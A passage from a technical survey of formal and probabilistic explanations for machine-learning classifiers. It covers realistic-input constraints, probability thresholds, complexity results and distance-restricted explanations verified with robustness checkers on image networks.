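Explanations from a sample can also contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that labels a mouse a mammal, with the explanation that it milks its young, and an eagle a non-mammal, with the explanation that it lays eggs. A sample without a platypus supports both explanations, but a platypus milks its young and lays eggs, so they imply opposite predictions for it. This cannot happen under a correct constraint over the whole domain. Siala and colleagues found anchors that conflict in the same way.

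### Learned models of realistic data

Nobody can write down rules for what makes an image realistic, and two photographs almost never have exactly the same pixel values. For data like this, researchers use a second model to judge which inputs are realistic.

The choice of model also matters for probability standards. Bassan and colleagues analyze independent distributions, which multiply together a separate probability for each feature. These distributions are convenient, but they can't exclude a husband who has never married. If 40% of people are husbands and a third have never married, an independent distribution gives that combination a probability of about 13%.

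In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) studied explanations that rely on an out-of-distribution detector, a classifier π that outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for others. A set of fixed features is then sufficient if every completion with π = 1 gets the same prediction as the original input. In their example, a decision tree sorts small images into zeros and ones, and the detector excludes pictures of other digits and of cats.

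The detector can be much harder to reason about than the classifier. Computing an ordinary abductive explanation of a decision tree takes only polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-hard when the detector is a neural network. Amir and colleagues prove more generally that the detector dominates the difficulty of the whole task. They also show that a classifier and a detector can be combined into a single model of the same type if both are neural networks or both are decision trees, but not if both are linear classifiers.

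If the detector rejects a realistic input, it can hide a real counterexample. Accepting an unrealistic input can make a good explanation fail, and a solver that searches for counterexamples is likely to find such inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes more generally that methods based on generative models, which learn to produce realistic data, add a model that someone must validate.

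A later paper, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, trains a network to output a set of features to hold fixed along with each prediction. In one version, training fills the remaining features with samples from a distribution that depends on the fixed ones, so a fixed "husband" would mostly come with "married". This encourages the network to choose sets that suffice for realistic inputs, but it doesn't prove that any given set does.

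*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) still requires a proof, but its explanations consist of similarity scores instead of pixels. These networks classify an image by how strongly its parts resemble learned examples, called prototypes. The method uses the scores in an explanation to derive limits on the remaining scores, then proves that no scores within those limits would change the class. The scores are fewer than pixels and more meaningful to people. However, the proof covers every set of scores within the limits, including sets that no real image would produce, so an impossible case can still count as a counterexample.

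### What the model does with unrealistic inputs

The case for excluding off-manifold inputs is that a model has never learned how to handle them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a model's behavior there as "extrapolation, not interpretation". Impossible counterexamples, such as an unmarried husband whose application is refused, are also of little use to an applicant.

The opposing argument is that a model's extrapolations are still part of its behavior. A deployed classifier returns a prediction for almost any input that its software accepts. If a clerk enters the wrong marital status, the classifier will still make a prediction for an unmarried husband. An attacker can deliberately choose strange inputs, and can also exploit the ones that explanation methods sample. Populations also change. If doctors start prescribing two drugs together that they used to keep apart, "the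 patient took drug A" may stop being a sufficient reason for a prediction.

Much of the dispute depends on why an input is impossible. Gorji and Rubin include constraints that come from how the data is encoded, such as a month stored as 12 yes-or-no features of which exactly one is yes. If the software creates those features itself, no user can submit a form with two months, so counting that input as a counterexample would be pointless. A rule that merely had no exceptions in last year's records is different, because a future input could still break it.

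An explanation can also state the constraints it relies on. To find which rules an explanation needs, an algorithm by Yu and colleagues removes them one at a time and checks whether the fixed set still guarantees the prediction. The man in sales could then read that his education, occupation and relationship were enough, provided that every husband is married. Readers can reject that rule if they doubt it, and they know that the guarantee doesn't cover exceptions to it.

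Image classifiers provide the best-known evidence that unrealistic inputs can reveal something about a model. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for small sets of pixels that kept a network confident when every other pixel was set to an average value. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, 5% of the pixels were usually enough. Four people who saw such fragments named the right class 19% of the time, compared with about 94% for whole images.

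Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on the fragments alone. The table shows accuracy on test images.

| Network | Whole images | Same network, chosen 5% | New network, chosen 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns that people can't see, and that the networks "overinterpret" them. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the network Inception-V3 needed about 9% of an image on average to reach 90% confidence. In one image of a traffic light, the sufficient pixels were in the sky. They argue that a faithful explanation should show such nonsensical grounds, and that methods that favor sensible-looking explanations may mislead users.

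The training experiment is less conclusive than it seems. The pixels were selected using the first network, to support its own prediction, so the selection itself may reveal the predicted class, and a new network could learn to use that signal. Consistent with this, one ResNet18 classified its own test fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained in the same way on whole images, reached only 25.8% on them. Either way, the first network is confident about fragments that mean nothing to people.

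Some evidence suggests that this also matters for realistic images. When Carter and colleagues randomly deleted 20% of pixels during training and testing, the networks needed larger fragments to reach the same confidence. Their accuracy rose by five to six percentage points on photographs corrupted by blur, noise or other distortions, but fell by one to three points on clean ones. The deletions may just have prepared the networks for noise, so the improvement doesn't prove that overinterpretation caused the earlier errors.

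Testing these fragments only on realistic images would still not show whether the network relies on them. Almost no other real photograph has exactly the same colors in the same 5% of positions, so a fragment could pass because there are almost no other images to test it against.

Later work has sometimes treated tiny fragments as a success. *EXP-CAM* (2025) finds sets of 1% to 2% of the pixels in handwritten digits that preserve both a network's label and its confidence. It presents these sets as sharper and more faithful than abductive explanations, which cover large parts of the digit. But an abductive explanation has to hold for every completion, while these sets have to work when the other pixels are inactive. Carter and colleagues would have reason to see such small sets as a sign of a possible defect in the network.

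*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) still uses the same kind of test for medical images. It counts a minimal set of pixels as sufficient if the classification stays the same when a mask covers all the others. This checks only one completion, an image that no scanner would produce.

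## Can an exact probability threshold replace certainty?

We can shorten an explanation by excluding impossible inputs, or by keeping the whole input domain and accepting a few counterexamples, provided we know how common they are. Probabilistic explanations require a computed or provably bounded precision, while Anchors only estimates it from samples. The Anchors search also doesn't guarantee that its rule is close to the shortest possible.

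Wäldchen and colleagues posed the problem in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019). One can fix the threshold τ and look for the smallest set that reaches it, but the resulting explanation may be long. Alternatively, one can fix a size limit k and look for the set with the highest precision, which may still be low.

Accepting a high probability instead of certainty can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the classifier outputs yes when the total is at least 1,250. For an input with every feature at 1, guaranteeing a yes requires fixing the first feature and 250 others. Fixing only the first gives a precision above 0.999999 if all completions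 are equally likely, because about half of the other 999 features will be 1 and only 250 need to be. The failure rate is below 10^−54, although more than 10^240 counterexamples exist.

### Why dropping features one at a time can fail

Precision can fall when an explanation fixes more features, as it did for the lender's second applicant. It can also fall for a classifier that returns yes when "a or not b" is true, given an input where a and b are both 1.

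| Fixed set | Completions | Completions that keep "yes" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only counterexample has a = 0 and b = 1. Fixing b at 1 removes two completions that kept the prediction, so the counterexample makes up a larger share of the remaining completions.

This undermines the deletion algorithm, which tries to free each feature only once. Suppose τ is 0.7. If the algorithm tries a first, it has to keep a, because b alone has a precision of only 1/2. It then frees b and returns {a}. If it tries b first, it frees b and then a, and returns the empty set. So the algorithm had to keep a in the first case only because b was still fixed. Under worst-case entailment, a feature that the algorithm has to keep at one step can never become removable later.

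Izza and colleagues describe the result of one such pass as locally minimal, meaning that dropping any single feature would leave a set that doesn't meet the threshold. The example shows that one pass doesn't always achieve this, since dropping a from {a} leaves the empty set, which still meets the threshold. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing does achieve it, and takes at most n + 1 passes for n features. Even then, dropping several features at once might leave a set that meets the threshold, and ruling that out can require checking every subset.

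### How hard the problem is

To find the smallest probabilistic explanation, an algorithm has to choose among exponentially many sets of features and, for each set, determine what share of exponentially many completions keeps the prediction. Such problems belong to a complexity class called NP^PP, in which "NP" refers to the choice and "PP" to the counting. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) states that deciding whether k features can reach the threshold is NP^PP-complete for any threshold from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1. Computer scientists believe that NP^PP-complete problems are much harder than those in NP or PP alone. At a threshold of exactly 1, no counting is necessary because one counterexample is enough to reject a set.

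Approximate answers are hard to find too. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. For 1,000 features and α = 0.1, this factor is about 500. An algorithm with that guarantee would hardly improve on returning all the features.

Those results concern neural networks and other general classifiers, but the problem is also hard for single decision trees. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite proofs that finding or even approximating the smallest probabilistic explanation of a tree's decision is NP-hard. For thresholds below 1, even a subset-minimal explanation cannot be found in polynomial time unless P = NP. With a full guarantee, a single pass of the deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal explanation for a tree. Lowering the threshold makes the problem harder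 because the algorithm can no longer rely on monotonicity.

| Model | Precision of a given set | Smallest set that reaches τ |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Easy to compute | NP-hard, also to approximate |
| Linear | Hard to compute exactly, easy to estimate | Hard exactly, easy if τ may shift slightly |
| Neural network | Hard to compute exactly, easy to estimate | NP^PP-hard, also to approximate |

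A set's precision is "easy to estimate" in the sense that random samples can bring the error down to, say, one percentage point, but they can't show whether the precision is just above or just below the threshold.

### An exception for linear classifiers

Linear classifiers are easier because we know which features to fix first, namely those with the highest scores. A feature's score is how much changing it would weaken support for the prediction. Subercaseaux and colleagues give an example with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, a threshold of 5 and the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The weighted total is 6, so the classifier predicts yes. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1.

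Under the uniform distribution, fixing features in order of their scores gives the highest precision for each size. With nothing fixed, the precision is 1/4. Fixing the first feature raises it to 1/2, adding the third raises it to 7/8, and adding the fourth makes the prediction certain. For τ = 0.8, the smallest explanation is therefore the first and third features. Adding the second feature to the first would lower precision from 1/2 to 3/8, because the second feature's current value counts against the prediction.

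The remaining step is to find the point in this order where precision reaches τ. Exact counting is infeasible for large linear models, and sampling fails if some set's precision is almost exactly τ. Subercaseaux and colleagues' algorithm therefore replaces τ with a threshold drawn at random between τ − ε and τ + ε, which is unlikely to fall very close to any candidate's precision. With probability 1 − γ, the algorithm returns a smallest explanation for the new threshold. Its running time is roughly proportional to d/(ε²γ²).

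A loan customer who wants a 95% explanation would arguably not mind one that holds for 94.9997% of applicants. A lender that promises 95% could be in legal trouble if it delivered less, but it can ask for 95.5% with a tolerance of half a point, which guarantees at least 95%. Allowing a tolerance doesn't help with decision trees, where the problem stays hard. In 2026, Koriche and colleagues still described the result for linear models as the main positive result of this kind.

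### Decision trees and naive Bayes in practice

Izza and colleagues (2022) mostly avoid the hard problem by accepting explanations that may not be the smallest. For a decision tree, they can compute precision exactly by counting the completions along each path. In their example, x1 and x2 range from 1 to 4, and x3 is 1 or 2. The input (4, 4, 2) gets a "yes", and the proposed explanation is x3 = 2.

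| Path through the tree | Prediction | Completions with x3 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 ≥ 2 | Yes | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| x1 ≥ 2, x2 = 1 | Yes | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| x1 ≥ 2, x2 ≥ 2, x3 = 2 | Yes | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | No | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| x1 ≥ 2, x2 ≥ 2, x3 = 1 | No | 0 |

Of the 16 completions, 15 keep the prediction, so the precision is 0.9375. A guarantee would also need x1 or x2.

Izza and colleagues applied this method to trees for seven datasets. The next table gives the average number of features in the deletion algorithm's explanations, with average precision in parentheses.

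| Dataset | τ = 1 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.9 | 6.3 (98.6%) | 5.8 (95.2%) |
| Dermatology | 4.4 | 4.1 (99.7%) | 4.0 (98.8%) |
| Chess endgames | 4.9 | 4.0 (98.1%) | 3.3 (95.4%) |
| Letter | 8.2 | 8.0 (99.5%) | 7.8 (97.8%) |
| Soybean | 6.5 | 6.4 (99.8%) | 6.1 (98.2%) |
| Spambase | 7.5 | 3.8 (96.5%) | 2.4 (92.2%) |
| Texture | 6.2 | 5.4 (99.4%) | 5.4 (99.4%) |

Giving up certainty shortened explanations only slightly on most of these datasets. At a threshold of 0.95, the average explanation lost less than one feature on six of the seven datasets, and only the Spambase explanations became much shorter. Results for decision diagrams were similar. On a lending dataset with nine features, the average explanation shrank from 7.9 features to 7.8 at a threshold of 0.95 and to 7.4 at 0.90.

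The difficulty of finding the smallest set mattered little here. The deletion algorithm took about 0.01 seconds or less on average, and at least 96% of its explanations for each tree were subset-minimal. A solver that searched for the smallest explanation took up to 18 seconds on average and shortened explanations by at most 0.2 features. The deletion algorithm succeeds partly because it first frees the features whose removal lowers precision the least.

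Anchors did worse than the exact method on the same trees. Its average precision reached 95% only on the chess data with uniform sampling. When it sampled from the training data, its explanations were also longer than the exact method's at the same threshold on all seven datasets. However, the exact method has access to the tree's structure, which Anchors lacks. The comparison also scored both methods by uniform precision, so it doesn't show which method's explanations hold more often for real inputs.

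For naive Bayes classifiers, which add up a score for each feature, Izza and colleagues round the scores to three decimal places. They go through the features one by one and count how many completions produce each possible total. They start from an abductive explanation and shorten it only if it is longer than a target size. The table shows their results for a target of seven features, with average precision in parentheses.

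| Dataset (features) | Abductive explanation | τ = 0.98 | τ = 0.90 | Within target at τ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (37) | 12.1 | 5.9 (98.7%) | 4.9 (96.0%) | 64% |
| Mushroom (23) | 10.7 | 6.5 (98.7%) | 3.8 (92.4%) | 96% |
| Adult (13) | 6.8 | 6.3 (99.6%) | 5.5 (97.9%) | 100% |
| Vote (17) | 5.3 | 5.3 (99.9%) | 5.2 (99.8%) | 100% |

Here the relaxation did help where the guaranteed explanations were long. On the chess and mushroom data, accepting a failure rate of up to 2% removed 4 to 6 features on average. But even at a threshold of 0.90, 36% of the chess explanations still had more than seven features. Shortening an explanation took less than two seconds on average for every dataset.

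### Guarantees without access to the model

These methods need a complete description of the classifier. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) proves that an algorithm can find short and precise explanations from the classifier's outputs alone. The algorithm avoids the hardness results because it only has to succeed for most inputs, and its explanations only have to be short relative to the average size of the smallest guaranteed explanation across all inputs.

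The algorithm uses noise sensitivity, which is the probability that the prediction changes when some features receive new random values. It repeatedly fixes the feature that reduces this probability the most, then checks the result's precision on random samples. The features it fixes form one path through a decision tree that imitates the classifier. The full tree could be too large to build, but the algorithm needs only the path for the input it is explaining.

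Blanc and colleagues show why choosing features by noise sensitivity can work better than the Anchors search. Suppose a classifier returns yes when exactly one of two features is 1 and ignores all the others. Fixing any single feature gives a precision of 1/2, so precision gives the greedy search in Anchors no basis for choosing the first feature. The search may add every irrelevant feature before it finds the relevant pair. Noise sensitivity distinguishes the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. If each feature has a 20% chance of receiving a new random value, the prediction changes with probability 0.18. Fixing one of the two relevant features reduces this to 0.10, while fixing an irrelevant one has no effect.

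The guarantee has little practical value so far. It covers most inputs drawn uniformly from all possible feature values, but real applicants are not distributed that way. The proven bound on length is also far too loose. Suppose the average guaranteed explanation has two features, and we allow a 5% failure rate and a 5% chance that the algorithm fails. An intermediate step of the proof then bounds the depth of the imitating tree by about 10^24, ignoring constant factors, even though no explanation can be longer than the number of features.

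Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, study the version with a size limit. They draw random inputs, record the classifier's predictions and use a solver to find the best rule with at most k features. The rule predicts the original class for inputs that match the explained input on those features, and the other class for the rest. A rule's loss is the share of inputs for which its prediction is wrong.

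By their theorem, an explanation's error (1 minus its precision) is, on average over the explained inputs, at most the loss of its rule plus a small sampling term. But the proof averages over inputs as if they all shared one rule, while the method finds a new rule for each input. Suppose a classifier outputs yes only when three yes-or-no features are all 1, and an explanation may name one feature. The best rules have an average loss of 10/64, but their explanations have an average error of 13/64. A rule's loss can therefore understate how often its explanation fails.

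The experiments don't depend on the theorem. The team explained neural networks on 25 datasets, with at most five features per explanation and uniform sampling. The average error was below 20% on 20 datasets and lower than Anchors' on all 25. For COMPAS it was 9%, compared with 59% for Anchors. But on the primary tumor data the error was 66%, so some decisions may have no good explanation with five features. The solver averaged about 60 seconds per explanation, its time limit, on 16 datasets, while Anchors took less than a second.

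Two details weaken the comparison. Anchors had an error of 97% on the credit approval data, and the team attributes such results to rules that predicted a different class than the model did. Part of the gap may therefore come from wrong labels instead of badly chosen features. Most of the uniform samples also described impossible inputs. The team divided each numerical attribute into three ranges, apparently with one yes-or-no feature per range, so a random sample can place a measurement in all three ranges or in none. Only three of the eight combinations place it in exactly one range. For the iris data, which has four measurements, about 2% of the samples would describe a possible flower.

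### Giving more weight to similar inputs

In 2026, Koriche and colleagues proved a bound that holds for every explained input, not just on average. Their explanations are short weighted formulas. For a loan with an 8% interest rate, for example, a formula might subtract 3 percentage points for a low debt ratio and add 11 for a short credit history. The formula must exactly reproduce the model's output for the explained input.

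They distinguish fidelity error from relevance error. Fidelity error measures how far the formula's output is from the model's across all inputs, and it is easy to estimate from samples. Relevance error covers only the inputs for which the formula gives the same output as it does for the explained input. If the formula amounts to a fixed set, relevance error is 1 minus precision.

The link between them depends on the distance-weighted distribution introduced earlier, in which an input that differs from the explained one on h features has a weight proportional to exp(−σh). This is equivalent to letting each feature keep its value independently with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ). All k features in the formula therefore keep their values with probability (1 + e^−σ)^−k. The errors on matching inputs are part of the total error, so dividing the total by that probability gives a bound:

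relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fidelity error

With five features, the factor is 2^5 = 32 under the uniform distribution (σ = 0). At σ = 1 it is 1.368^5, or about 4.8, and at σ = 3 it is 1.050^5, or about 1.3. So if the fidelity error is 2%, the relevance error is at most 64%, 10% and 2.6% respectively.

The bound can be exact. For the lender that requires an adequate income and at least one clean record out of five, a formula that uses only income is wrong for one of the 64 inputs, so its fidelity error under the uniform distribution is 1/64. The income explanation has one feature, so the bound is twice this error, or 1/32, which equals the explanation's true failure rate.

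The bound can also be very loose. Suppose the lender approved half of the applicants with an inadequate income for reasons unrelated to income. The income explanation would be just as precise for applicants with an adequate income, but the fidelity error would rise to about 27% and the bound to 53%. A search for low fidelity error can therefore miss good explanations.

A larger σ tightens the bound partly by putting more weight on the input being explained, which makes high precision easier to reach. At σ = 3, each of the lender's five credit records keeps its value with probability 0.95. Among inputs with an adequate income, about 78% of the weight then falls on the applicant whose approval is being explained, so precision is at least about 0.78 however the other inputs are classified. The next section considers limits that exclude distant inputs altogether.

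### What a short explanation leaves out

The argument for accepting counterexamples is that people can't use long explanations. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work on memory for the view that more than nine features are probably too many. Koriche and colleagues cite a stricter limit of four or five interacting variables. By the nine-feature limit, the guaranteed explanations for decision trees were already short enough on average, but those for the chess and mushroom classifiers were not.

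These limits concern what people can hold in mind while they reason. An applicant can reread a written explanation, so a list of ten facts may be less of a burden than the memory research suggests. The experiments in this section measured length and precision, not whether people understood the explanations. Many readers would plausibly prefer two facts with a 2% failure rate to six facts with none, but that needs testing on people.

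A more serious problem is that a precise number can describe the wrong population. Subercaseaux and colleagues take a 95% explanation of a refused loan to mean that 95% of applicants with the same profile would also be refused. But their definition gives equal weight to every combination of the remaining features. The two percentages agree only if real applicants are spread evenly across those combinations.

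In their linear example, precision depends heavily on the assumed feature distribution. Fixing the first feature gives a failure rate below 10^−54 if each of the other 999 features equals 1 with probability 0.5. If that probability is 0.25, the expected number of ones is just under the required 250, and precision falls to about 0.5. If it is 0.2, precision is below 0.001. Computing precision exactly does not remove this dependence.

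Even with the right distribution, an explanation with high average precision can fail for everyone in a particular group. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's applicants have an adequate income. Thirty of them recently moved to the country, and the lender's software records each one's missing credit history as five bad records and refuses them all. The lender approves the other 970, who have clean records. "Your income was adequate" then has a precision of 0.97, which passes a threshold of 0.95, but it is wrong for every newcomer.

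If a group makes up a share s of the people an explanation covers, the explanation can fail for as much as (1 − τ)/s of that group, capped at 100%. With τ = 0.95, it can fail for everyone in a group that makes up 5% of those people, half of a group that makes up 10%, or a fifth of a group that makes up 25%. A higher threshold protects only groups above a certain size. Computing precision separately for each group is a better check, but it requires group membership data, which the classifier's features may not include.

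A convenient distribution can hide such a group. Each of the five credit records is bad for 3% of the lender's applicants with an adequate income. Someone who uses these correct rates but treats the records as independent will calculate that all five are bad with probability 0.03^5, and will report a precision of 0.99999998. The real failure rate is 3%, because the same applicants have all five bad records.

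One remedy is to give both explanations. If an algorithm shortens an abductive explanation, as Izza and colleagues do for naive Bayes, the dropped features are already known. The lender could tell an approved applicant that an adequate income was enough for approval in 97% of cases, and that an adequate income and a clean first record together guaranteed it. This adds only one fact and shows the applicant that credit records can decide the outcome.

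## What does a guarantee limited to nearby inputs show?

Koriche and colleagues give similar inputs more weight but still give distant ones some. A distance-restricted explanation guarantees the prediction for every completion within a distance ε of the explained input, and guarantees nothing about completions farther away. Marques-Silva describes this as trading a globally valid explanation for a locally valid one that existing software can compute.

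### How explanations change with distance

The l∞ distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single feature, so a limit of 0.05 lets every free feature change by up to 0.05 at once. It is a common alternative to Hamming distance and to the l1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the differences. The image experiments below all use l∞.

The example from Huang and Marques-Silva in the first section shows how much the minimal explanations depend on the limit. Their classifier outputs 1 when 0 < x1 < 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3, and the explained input is (1, 1, 1). The table gives the minimal explanations for the l∞ distance.

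| Limit ε (l∞) | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | The empty set |
| Above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {x1}, {x2} and {x3} |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {x1} and {x2, x3} |
| Above 0.5, up to 1 | {x1} |
| Above 1, up to 2 | {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} |
| Above 2 | {x1, x2, x3} |

If the explanation fixes only x1, the other two features can each rise to 1 + ε, so their sum can reach 2 + 2ε. This is within the permitted 4 if ε is at most 1. If the explanation fixes nothing, x1 can also fall to 1 − ε, and 4(1 − ε) ≥ 2 + 2ε holds only if ε is at most 1/3.

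The other measures give different results. Under the l1 distance, the explanation is the empty set for limits up to 0.5, {x1} for limits from 0.5 to 2, and all three features for larger limits. Under Hamming distance, all three features are needed even at a limit of 1, because a large enough change to any one of them flips the output.

A fixed set that is sufficient at one distance is sufficient at every smaller distance, since a smaller limit only removes completions. But the number of explanations in the table falls from three to one as the distance ε grows, although Huang and Marques-Silva write that it never falls. Their formal result is only that if changing certain features can flip the prediction within a small distance, it can also do so within a larger one. A larger ε can also lead to a shorter explanation. At ε = 0.45 the deletion algorithm returns {x2, x3} if it tries to free x1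 first, while at ε = 0.7 it always returns {x1}.

The change can also be abrupt. In the majority vote among eleven yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, the empty set is sufficient up to a Hamming distance of 5. At a distance of 6, an explanation needs six features, as many as over the whole domain. From that distance on, the Hamming standard gives the same explanations for this input as worst-case entailment, although the two standards coincide for every input only at a distance of 11.

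### Explanations from a robustness checker

An adversarial example is an input that is close to a given input but gets a different prediction. Many tools can search for adversarial examples or prove that none exists within a distance ε. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that a counterexample to a distance-restricted explanation is an adversarial example that leaves the fixed features unchanged. Any robustness checker that can hold some features constant can therefore test whether fixing a given set of features guarantees the prediction within ε.

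Their algorithm is the deletion algorithm with the solver replaced by a robustness checker, called once for each feature. The explanation is guaranteed to be minimal only if every call reaches an answer. If a call runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature fixed, as if the checker had found a counterexample. The explanation is still sufficient but may include unnecessary features.

Huang and Marques-Silva tested this on 45 networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 neurons in six hidden layers. Earlier exact methods had handled networks with a few tens of neurons. However, these networks have only five input features, so each explanation took five calls, while an image with hundreds of pixels requires hundreds. Each call in their tests could run for up to 80 minutes.

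Some robustness methods use sampling instead of proof. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and a share p > 1/2 of the copies gets that class, the result stays the same for all inputs within a Euclidean distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p = 0.95, this distance is about 1.64σ. Adding noise only to the features outside a fixed set gives a distance-restricted guarantee for that set.

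This guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original network. Since p is estimated from samples, the guarantee also comes with a confidence level, as an anchor's precision does. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) likewise say in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that sampling methods in general can offer probabilistic guarantees but not absolute ones.

### Explaining image networks

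*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the deletion algorithm to images. It changes each pixel separately, measures the effect on the network's confidence, and tries to free the least influential pixels first. On MNIST digits, with ε at 5% of the pixel range, the average explanation contained 181 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. When pixels were tried in random order, the average was 294 pixels. On GTSRB traffic signs, with ε at only 0.5%, the average explanation contained 357 pixels and took 854 seconds.

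The MNIST explanations are much shorter than the roughly 500-pixel explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues needed in 2018 for a guarantee over the whole domain. The networks differ, but one would expect shorter explanations when each free pixel can change by at most 5%.

Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors, whose explanations averaged 495 pixels on MNIST. They laid each anchor over 1,000 other images, and only 37 of 100 MNIST anchors and 15 of 100 traffic-sign anchors always preserved the prediction. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but this figure comes from its proof, which covers only small changes to each pixel outside the explanation. The Anchors test replaced those pixels entirely. They did not run this test on VeriX's explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how many would have passed.

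Later systems are mostly designed to make fewer or faster calls to a checker. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, tests groups of pixels together and splits a group only when the test fails. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids most exact checks by calculating how much each free pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead.

In their example, the predicted class has a margin of 10 over one rival class and 20 over another. Freeing feature 1 could use up 2 of the first margin and 8 of the second. The amounts are 7 and 4 for feature 2, and 3 and 3 for feature 3. FAME frees feature 3 first because it uses at most 30% of either margin, the smallest maximum of the three. It can then free feature 1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing feature 2 as well could bring the first total to 12, which exceeds the margin of 10, so feature 2 stays fixed.

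These calculations become too pessimistic when many pixels can vary at once. FAME therefore first limits how many can vary, frees a group of pixels under that limit, and recalculates. The table compares FAME with VeriX+, using ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s |
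| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave shorter explanations on three. Its explanations may include unnecessary pixels, but running VeriX+ afterward removed fewer than nine of them on average. All four networks are small, and the fully connected ones have only 20 hidden neurons.

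On a larger network for CIFAR-10 photographs, exact methods ran out of time or memory, while FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per image. Boumazouza and colleagues report that this search freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, but the complete method freed only 241. The complete method's extra steps should free more pixels, so the two averages may cover different images. The average explanation would contain about 550 pixels by the first figure and 780 by the second, more than half the image in either case.

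In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) explain networks with up to 230,000 neurons. Many checks time out at this size, so their method separates the features that produced a counterexample from those whose status is unknown. It also lets the unknown features vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The table gives averages over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one. The last column shows the time needed when the method instead fixes every feature whose check times out.

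| Neurons, dataset | ε | Features with a counterexample | Unknown features | Minutes | Minutes if timeouts stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000, MNIST | 0.25 | 160 | 94 | 10 | 45 |
| 25,000, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 210 | 252 | 19 | 150 |
| 230,000, MNIST | 0.25 | 207 | 249 | 74 | 239 |
| 230,000, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 467 | 266 | 109 | 425 |

When timeouts stayed fixed, the checks found no counterexamples on these networks. Every feature in those explanations, including an average of 452 pixels on MNIST for the larger network, was included only because a check had timed out. A reader could easily mistake these for the pixels that matter to the network's prediction. Listing features kept because of a timeout separately from those kept because of a counterexample avoids this mistake, but it doesn't shorten the explanations.

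Contrastive explanations can be long too. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, ran up to 30 checks in parallel to find minimal sets of pixels that could flip a prediction if changed. For a convolutional MNIST network with ε = 0.15, the search took about 16 minutes and the average set contained 572 pixels. When each pixel can change only a little, flipping the prediction may require changing hundreds of them together, and a set that large is hardly useful to someone who asks what would have changed the result.

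### Empty explanations

If the network makes the same prediction for every input within ε, the empty set of features is sufficient. Izza and Marques-Silva treat it as the only explanation, while Wu and colleagues say that no valid explanation exists and that the user needs a larger ε. The user learns that the prediction is stable near this input but not which features the network relied on. Boumazouza and colleagues exclude such inputs from their MNIST and GTSRB averages, which therefore cover only images on which the network is not robust.

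A nonempty minimal explanation is evidence that the prediction is not robust. For each feature in it, some change within ε to that feature and the features outside the explanation flips the prediction, unless the algorithm kept the feature only because a check timed out.

Wu and colleagues apply VeriX to a network that guides a taxiing aircraft by using camera images to estimate its distance from the centerline. From explanations at ε = 5%, they suggest that modest changes, such as different brightness due to the weather, will leave the estimate acceptably accurate. They seem to overlook that the guarantee holds the explanation's pixels constant, while a change in the weather would alter those as well. If the checker found a counterexample for even one of those pixels, some change of at most 5% per pixel pushes the estimate outside the accepted range.

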